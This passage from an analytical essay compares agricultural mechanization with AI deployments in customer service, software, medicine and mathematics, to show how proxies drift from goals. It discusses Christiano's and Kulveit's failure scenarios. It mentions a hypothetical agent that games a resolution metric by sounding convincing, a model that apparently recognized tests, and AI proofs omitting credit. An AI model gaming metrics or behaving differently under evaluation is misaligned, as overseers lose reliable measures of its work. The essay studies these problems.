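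The remaining step is to cut this down to three dimensions so that the inputs form an ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that the right choice of cut does this, but he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why. He disclosed that he had used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some calculations. So explaining a result has become a separate job, but AI can help with it too.

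*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes problem 728 as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. The system ultimately produced a Lean proof, which Sothanaphan translated into ordinary mathematics so that more people could read it.

### Answers and understanding in 2026

Some mathematicians are delighted by machine-checked proofs. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University called the verification of Helfgott's proof "huge." Buzzard expects modern research to be formalized "on the fly," and Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, has praised Axiom's work. Laurent Lafforgue, a Fields medalist, is more doubtful, and said in a lecture at Fudan University in October that AI-generated mathematics loses its meaning if mathematicians have not studied and checked it. 金融界's brief report, *Axiom被曝24天将有限单群分类定理形式化，代码库超4000万行* (2026),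 gives no more of his argument, but adds that the mathematician Ingrid Daubechies does not think AI will make mathematicians obsolete.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because Lichtman and Buzzard could praise better checking without implying that understanding is dispensable. The views differ on how much an unexplained theorem is worth. An engineer who only needs to know whether a method always works can use a verified answer without an explanation. For someone who studies a subject in order to understand it, the same answer may be worth little until somebody explains it. Lafforgue's remark implies that a theorem has no value without understanding, whereas the engineer would say that understanding adds to the value the theorem already has.

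Some benchmarks already define success as a verified answer only. Lean Eval, for example, counts a problem as solved only if its checking program accepts the proof. This is a sensible way to compare AI systems, but it would become specification drift if journals or universities gradually came to treat passing the same check as the whole of mathematical achievement. Some of the people building formal libraries distinguish between the two. Tau Ceti, a large Lean library that AI writes and people plan, is explicitly not meant to curate and digest mathematical knowledge in the way Mathlib does.

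The kernel also cannot check credit, since a Lean proof can be valid without naming anyone. The Yang–Mills committee accepted OpenAI's proof but found that it did not properly credit the earlier work its construction builds on. Missing credit is unfair to the people who did that work, and it makes the result harder to understand because readers cannot trace where the ideas came from.

Douglas and colleagues had held back OpenAI's material while they reviewed it, a controversial decision. They still think a short, fixed delay is valuable, because the proof can then be published with an explanation of what it does and does not establish. But they concluded that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. In late November they released everything they had, marked what they had not yet assessed, and listed the problems they knew of. They also plan meetings to help other researchers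 understand the work.

Another approach is to grade the qualities that Lean does not check. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. About 30 expert referees, who did not know which system had written which solution, scored each solution separately for correctness, exposition and attribution. A correct proof therefore still gets a low score for exposition if it is badly explained, or for attribution if it fails to credit the people whose ideas it used.

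## What the cases share, where they differ and what follows for AI

The two tables below compare the four harvests with the four uses of AI. Medicine has two rows because the risk scores and the eye screening went wrong in different ways.

| Case | What people changed | Announced? | Who gained | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canning tomatoes | The plant, the fields, what canners accepted | Yes, to growers and canners | Remaining growers, canners, shoppers | Pickers, small growers, probably eaters who cared about flavor |
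| Cotton | Leaf removal in the field, lint cleaning at the gin | Yes, within the trade | Gins, growers of trashy cotton | Mills spinning fine yarn, growers who paid for needless cleaning |
| Sugar beets | The seed | Yes | Growers and factories | Spring field workers |
| Wine grapes | Vineyard layout, picking hours, sorting | Yes, to wineries | Growers | Pickers |
| Customer service | What counts as a resolved conversation | To businesses, not to their customers | Sellers, businesses, customers with simple questions | Customers who gave up, contractors' staff |
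| Software | Tests as the standard, projects arranged for agents | Yes | Developers who want quick patches | Maintainers who repair them |
| Patient risk scores | Nothing later on; cost stood in for need from the start | Known in the industry | Health systems that wanted a ready-made score | Sicker patients with low bills, many of them Black |
| Eye screening | Which photographs count, clinic routines | To nurses, when it rejected a photograph | Patients with readable photographs | Patients who had to travel to a specialist |
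| Mathematics | The form of the proof | Yes, in public code | People who need a reliable answer | People who wanted an explanation, researchers who got no credit |

| Case | Who could see the loss | How long detection took | Corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canning tomatoes | Pickers saw the lost jobs; only eaters could judge flavor | Jobs, at once; nobody measured flavor | Soft fruit, after 1970; jobs, no; flavor, unknown |
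| Cotton | Mills, from broken yarn | Within about ten years | Partly |
| Sugar beets | Growers and factories, by weighing and testing | One harvest | Yield, yes; jobs, no |
| Wine grapes | Winemakers and tasters | Months, for young wine | Wine, mostly; jobs, no |
| Customer service | The customer, and the business if it checked | About 15 months at Klarna | Partly |
| Software | Maintainers | At review, or years later for hidden duplication | Partly |
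| Patient risk scores | Researchers with access to patients' records | At least four years | Mostly, in the manufacturer's test |
| Eye screening | Nurses and patients | The same day | Partly, during the study |
| Mathematics | Experts in the subject | Until an expert read the statement | Case by case |

Nine rows can't show how often redesign does harm, because people are more likely to write about a case when something has gone wrong. The detection times are also measured from different events, so only large differences between them mean much.

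People made almost all of these changes openly, so secrecy explains very little. The Henry Ford's *Mechanizing the Tomato Harvest* quotes the Department of Agriculture's 1968 yearbook on the new tomatoes, which "all ripen near same time, come from vine easily, and are firm fruited." That description was accurate but left out flavor. An announcement can fully describe a change to the people who buy the product without reaching the people who bear the loss.

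Correction came fastest where the people who noticed the loss could also refuse the product or pay less for it, as sugar factories and wineries could. Cotton mills noticed broken yarn every day but waited much longer for a correction, because the price still depended on how the cotton looked. Nurses in the Thai clinics had no control over which photographs the algorithm accepted, but Google's researchers were watching on site, and the procedure changed during the study.

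Unemployment was the easiest harm to see, and the people who lost their jobs got the least help. The tomato pickers knew at once that their work was gone. No test of the product would have saved their jobs, since even a perfect flavor standard would have protected only the people eating the tomatoes.

The harvest cases and the AI cases both include losses that people caught quickly and losses that lasted for years. One difference is how fast a standard can change. The federal grade for fresh tomatoes dated from 1938 and was still in use thirty years later, while Intercom changed both its billing and its headline metric within a few months in 2026.

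Specification drift in the strict sense is less common than loss. The clearest example of drift is the canners' eventual acceptance of lower quality, and Intercom's billing for handoffs is a milder one.

### Why the standard and the goal came apart

The machine's limits explain much about the harvests, including why tomatoes had to ripen together and why each beet seed had to produce only one seedling. They don't explain the problem with the risk scores, which a better machine would not have fixed. Software could already predict illness, but the developers had it predict cost.

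The difficulty of measurement explains more of the cases. A breeder can't hold a taste panel for thousands of seedlings, and a company can't see whether a customer's router works. Factories could measure sugar content, and it rose along with yield. But people also left available measurements out of their standards, including short fiber in cotton, soluble solids in fresh tomatoes and the hospital's own records of its patients' illnesses.

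Some of those omissions benefited whoever set the standard. Canners who wanted mechanization paid extra for machine-picked fruit, and Intercom earns 99 cents when a customer gives up silently. But some of Intercom's other rules cost it money, and health systems had little to gain from the bad risk score. The interests of those who set a bad standard help explain why it lasts, but they don't prove that anyone chose it to serve those interests.

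Several cases are also alike in that two qualities usually came together when people did the work by hand, so a standard that covered one was good enough for both. Cotton with little leaf in it had usually also escaped rough cleaning. Anyone who had checked a proof had also followed its argument. A programmer who added a working function to a library had probably read enough of the library to avoid duplicating what was there. Once machines did the work, one quality could be present without the other, and the same standard protected only the one it covered.

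This suggests looking, before deploying AI, for the qualities that nobody wrote down because a competent person supplied them automatically, since these are the most at risk.

### Optimizing what is easy to measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) bases a prediction about society on the difficulty of measurement. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep using the ones that work. But trial and error can't help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. That decision requires understanding what would help create such a society and why.

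Machine learning can try far more strategies than people can, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. For example, a police force that wants fewer reported crimes can prevent crime or suppress complaints, and a powerful search for ways to lower that number will find both.

Christiano expects this to happen slowly. For a while, people will notice the problems, improve the proxies and restrict the worst abuses. Eventually the system will become too complicated for people to repair by their own reasoning. They will need automated help, which will itself pursue something easy to measure. Many people will be getting richer in the meantime, and informed people will disagree about whether things are going well. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. (The second part of the essay is about AI systems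 that seek influence for themselves, which none of the cases here tests.)

The early part of this story fits the cases. At Alibaba, an AI assistant raised customers' ratings without a significant change in how many came back with the same problem. Repairs also still work. Cotton buyers got instruments that measure strength, and eye specialists began reviewing the photographs that the algorithm refused. Nothing in these cases shows that repair will become impossible, which is what would make the outcome a catastrophe.

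*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* restates the worry as a matter of degree, that easy goals will be optimized so heavily that they stop tracking what people want. Its author had trouble seeing why this is likely enough to worry about.

One reason for doubt is that qualities that are hard to measure can become easier to measure. DNA markers now let a breeder select for flavor without tasting every plant, and a language model may learn to judge whether code is readable. On Christiano's view, this could just shift the problem to the new measure, which someone then has to check. Breeders can trust the tomato markers because people tasted the tomatoes first. An AI grader also has to be based on human judgments, and someone has to collect new ones as the systems being graded learn what scores well.

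### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. It puts more weight on the fact that these institutions need people. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to pay for labor. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep their support. "Rentier" states, which rely on oil or similar revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

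If AI did most of the work, other governments might come to resemble rentier states. Institutions could drift away from human interests even while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals."

Once tomato growers had mechanical harvesters, they had less reason to fear a strike, and nobody made them compensate the pickers they no longer needed. During this time, the machine-picked tomatoes could still meet the canners' standard.

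Displaced pickers could at least look for work that no machine did. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may differ from earlier machines because it could compete with people in nearly every kind of mental work at once. In the milder of two possible outcomes they describe, people remain comfortable but have little say in where the economy goes. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities even as total output grows.

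Taxing AI and distributing the money would help with income but could make the political problem worse. Citizens who live on government payments and no longer fund the government have less power over it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people then benefit from the economy only as long as the state serves their interests.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios like this one take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. Progress hasn't stopped since 2025, but the scenario also depends on people becoming unnecessary in nearly every role, which the AI cases don't show so far. Maintainers still decide which patches to merge. Many of Klarna's customers typed "Agent" to get a person, and Klarna eventually recruited more people. Such pressure works when customers have money to spend and another company to go to, which Kulveit and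 colleagues fear people could lose.

They propose watching for the change by measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital, and by counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems mostly make. Both measures would be useful, but they are proxies too. A company could report that a person made every decision when the person had only signed what the software recommended.

### How a score replaces a value

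Christiano and Kulveit describe pressures on organizations, while the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen focuses more on how a measure affects the people who use it. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on vacation in Europe who wouldn't go to the opera with a friend because they wouldn't get enough steps on their Fitbits. They had probably never decided that walking mattered more than art or friendship.

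Nguyen calls this *value capture*. A person with rich or still-forming values meets a simplified version of them, usually a number, and "the simplified version takes over" without the person adapting it (Nguyen, interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, 2026).

This goes beyond responding to incentives. Nguyen draws on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder into the *U.S. News* rankings of American law schools. A school that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants, so its administrators had to seek a higher rank whatever they believed. Many applicants were under no such pressure, yet they stopped asking what kind of legal education they wanted and aimed for the "best" school. Similarly, the United Nations publishes its Human Development Index with a long warning that the ranking oversimplifies quality of life, but governments became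 very invested in their positions even though no reward was attached.

Application capture, as Nguyen calls it, is the version most relevant to drift. People still give the old answer when asked what they value, but they judge their daily work by the metric. A customer service director might sincerely say that the aim is to solve customers' problems, then evaluate every month by the resolution rate. Since the stated goal never changes, the director has no decision to reconsider.

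The cases contain only modest evidence that people's values changed. Most of the gins and software companies were responding to financial incentives, which they could do without changing their values. Cotton growers who wanted lint cleaning on every bale are a better candidate, because on average it cost them money. They seem to have wanted the better grade for its own sake, although they may not have worked out that they were losing money.

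Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always wrong. A ready-made standard is quick to adopt and easy to justify to others, though it isn't designed for any particular user. The international cotton standards let a mill buy from growers it would never meet, which standards tailored to each mill couldn't have done. As an alternative to capture, Nguyen suggests using a metric for a trial period. Someone might aim for a step count for a few months, then ask whether they feel healthier, and keep the target, change it or drop it. A company can do the same with a resolution rate if it decides in advance when to review the metric and what would count as a reason to change or drop it.

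### Making farms and customers legible

The political scientist James Scott described a parallel pattern in governments in *Seeing Like a State*, which Henry Farrell summarizes in *High Modernism made our world*. A government can't see its people directly, so it relies on statistics and categories, and then tends to remake society to fit them. Long-distance markets do something similar with grades and standards.

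Scott contrasted two kinds of knowledge. *Techne* can be written down as exact rules. *Metis* comes from long practice at tasks that are similar but rarely identical, like a peasant's knowledge of a particular piece of land and its weather. Large schemes that relied on *techne* and overrode *metis* often did badly, and some, such as Soviet collectivization, were disasters.

The harvester's history fits Scott's argument only in part. The flat, irrigated fields near Fresno, with their uniform vines, look like an example of it, but Hanna and Lorenzen had plenty of practical knowledge. They spent years in the field watching fruit burst and changing both the plant and the machine, and their system did what they designed it to do. But it left out the picker's ability to judge each tomato and the breeder's habit of tasting the fruit.

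Farrell admires Scott's criticism but finds no convincing general alternative in it. Very few people, and not even most peasants, want to return to a society run on peasant knowledge, and modern life depends on the simplifications Scott attacked. One of Farrell's readers suggests in a comment that Scott's real target was simplification backed by authoritarian force. On that reading, a scheme is less dangerous when people can refuse it or argue with it, so it matters a good deal whether a customer can reach a person or a grower can find another buyer.

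Farrell also asks whether machine learning could capture some of the tacit knowledge that rules miss, and leaves the question open. Customer service provides a partial answer. An old telephone menu made the caller choose from a list, but Fin can respond to a complaint phrased in the customer's own words, so the customer no longer has to simplify the problem. The company's record is as crude as before, because the conversation is still filed as resolved or unresolved.

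### Factories that moved their machines

The history of electric power is a good reason not to treat every large rearrangement as suspicious, even though Scott's account might make it look that way. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, studied why American factories gained so little from electricity at first. For about three decades, manufacturing output relative to labor and capital grew less than 1 percent a year, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5 percent a year.

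At first, factories often added electric motors to their existing equipment. One motor turned a shaft, and belts carried the power to a group of machines. In the 1920s, more factories gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, so materials moved faster and with less backtracking. Buildings could be lighter because they no longer had to hold up heavy shafts, and workers could alter one department without shutting down the whole plant.

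The delay made sense because many old plants still worked, and replacing them early would have lost money. David and Wright also credit cheaper electricity and a change in the labor market. After mass immigration from Europe ended, wages relative to prices rose to between 50 and 70 percent above their level a decade earlier, and employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer.

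*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) disputes how long the gains took. It compares industries with high and low energy use, in counties near early hydroelectric plants and in counties farther away. If cheap power drove the gains, energy-intensive industries should have pulled ahead mainly where hydropower was close. They did so by 1900. By 1920, being within 70 kilometers of a plant was associated with about 10 percent faster productivity growth for an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use than for one at the 25th. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, these factories had also changed their equipment and their mix of workers.

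On this evidence, the national gains were slow mainly because cheap power was slow to reach most factories. Rearranging the work accompanied the gains but seems to have been less of an obstacle than David believed. The gains were also uneven. Employment grew in industries with small firms but not in those with large ones, and labor's share of income fell at first.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds a delay in modern factories too. Plants that adopted industrial AI became less productive at first, and those that got through this period later grew faster on average. The data are from 2017 and 2021, when AI systems were much weaker than today's, but the adjustment problems observed, such as unfinished goods piling up, could occur with any new system.

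Electrification is strong evidence that people should be willing to reorganize work around a new machine, but weaker evidence that they should change the standard for judging the results. A factory owner who moved the lathes into a straight line still had to sell the same kind of parts to buyers who could inspect them. A company that changes what counts as a solved problem therefore can't cite electrification as a precedent.

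A short trial can mislead in either direction. In the breeder's model, early gains hid a later loss, while in the factories industrial AI brought losses before gains, as single-germ beets had. It helps to know which qualities a trial left out, since those are the most likely to get worse while the results improve.

### What more capable AI would fix

Better AI should require less rearrangement of the workplace. Agents can now do the slow work of formalizing proofs, and one eye-screening algorithm outperformed human graders even on images classed as unreadable. A clinic that spends heavily on perfect photographs may not need them with next year's software. This is an argument against rebuilding a workplace around a particular model's weaknesses.

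Measuring success is a separate problem. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company that counts every conversation as resolved unless the customer asks for more help. The company tries two replacements for its current agent. One solves more problems, and the other solves no more than the current agent but sounds more convincing.

| | Current agent | More capable agent | More convincing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
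| Problem solved | 600 | 800 | 600 |
| Not solved, customer leaves | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Not solved, customer asks for more help | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Counted as resolved | 800 | 900 | 900 |
| Counted resolutions that are false | 25% | 11% | 33% |

Both replacements raise the resolution rate from 80 to 90 percent. A manager who saw only that rate would have no reason to prefer the replacement that helped 200 more people. If the company trained an agent to raise the rate, training would reward both kinds of improvement equally.

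More capable models do help with measurement when the evidence is written down somewhere. A strong model reviewing a patch could notice that the patch duplicates a function elsewhere in the library. It could also compare a Lean statement with older papers, and might have found the 1996 paper containing the condition missing from Erdős problem 124. An agent with access to payment records can confirm that a refund went out.

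It helps much less when nobody has recorded the fact that matters. Even a perfect reader can't tell from a retinal photograph whether the patient later got treatment, or from a chat whether the router works. In other cases people haven't yet decided what they want, and a better programmer can only explain the choices to them.

More capable systems may also be harder to measure if they recognize tests, as GPT-6.2 Astra showed signs of doing. Greater capability therefore removes the need for many of the changes people made because a machine was clumsy, but for fewer of those they made because the goal was hard to observe. It doesn't change the interests of whoever sets the standard.

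### Checks and what they miss

When a standard changes, the simplest precaution is to keep calculating the old one as well. The cotton industry had nine years to compare instrument readings of color with the classers' judgments before the instruments took over. With Fin, calculating the rate under the old formula would show that a jump from 33 to 50 percent came from the change in definition. Running both formulas costs almost nothing, but it is expensive to pay people to grade cotton that an instrument has already graded.

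This check misses any fault that the two measures share. For example, both of Fin's resolution rates count a silent customer as a success. The old standard also has to stay the same, unlike the canners' "present standards" for flavor. A better baseline is something physical or fixed, such as a cotton sample, a set of old patches or a plot of tomatoes grown from seed that predates the harvester.

Excluded cases are also easy to count, since the records usually exist already. A clinic could report that an eye-screening system is 96 percent accurate on the 80 percent of photographs the system accepts, rather than just 96 percent accurate. A report of how many papers Lean has checked should also give the number of papers whose Lean code doesn't state the main theorem. Someone has to decide what counts as an exclusion, and sellers may dislike the result.

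The count still leaves out people who never entered the system, such as a patient who heard about the wasted trips and stayed home. Fewer exclusions also aren't always better. The algorithm tested in Moga accepted photographs it should have rejected.

Checking a sample by hand can reveal what neither formula covers. In the customer service example, a reviewer could contact 50 customers from each agent's counted resolutions. About 6 of the capable agent's customers would still have a problem, compared with about 17 of the convincing agent's, which is usually enough to tell the agents apart. Smaller differences require much larger samples, and the company would need to contact about 1,900 customers for each agent to distinguish reliably between false-resolution rates of 11 and 14 percent.

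Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a reviewer checks 300 random cases and finds no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In a service with a million users, that could mean 10,000 people. A company worried about a rare, severe failure has to sample at random and also search where the failure is most likely, among unusual requests and vulnerable customers.

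Reviewers also make mistakes, as METR found with its maintainers, so the sample should include some human work and some old work, all unlabeled.

Some losses can be found only by tracking what happens to people afterward. A company can record who contacts it again within a week, and a clinic can record who reached a specialist and who eventually lost vision. Of the checks, this one comes closest to measuring the goal itself, but it is slow, takes staff, and requires personal data that people may reasonably not want a company to keep.

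Later outcomes have many causes, so a high rate of repeat contact or a fall in blindness is hard to interpret without a comparison. Assigning some cases at random to the old process provides one, but it means some people get whichever service turns out to be worse. People who give up still go uncounted unless someone contacts them.

The last check is to record who approved each change of standard. The record should give the old and new wording, the reason, who is likely to lose out and the date of the next review. Nguyen argues in *Objectivity Laundering* that metrics hide that someone made a choice, because a number looks like a finding. Recording a name and a reason makes the choice visible again. Asking who was likely to lose out would also have made someone at the University of California responsible for looking into whom the harvester would hurt.

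Keeping such records takes time and could discourage useful changes, so they are best reserved for standards that decide payment, access or acceptance. Approval can also become a formality, particularly when the approver benefits from the change. The Yang–Mills committee concluded that the group applying a policy on releasing proofs shouldn't also set it. The same separation would help a company whose sales team wants a more generous definition of success.

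A register of approvals is least effective when standards drift slowly. If maintainers gradually get used to thin documentation, nobody proposes a new standard, so there is nothing to sign. The review date then matters more than the signature, because on that date someone has to compare current work with the old samples, even if no one remembers changing anything.
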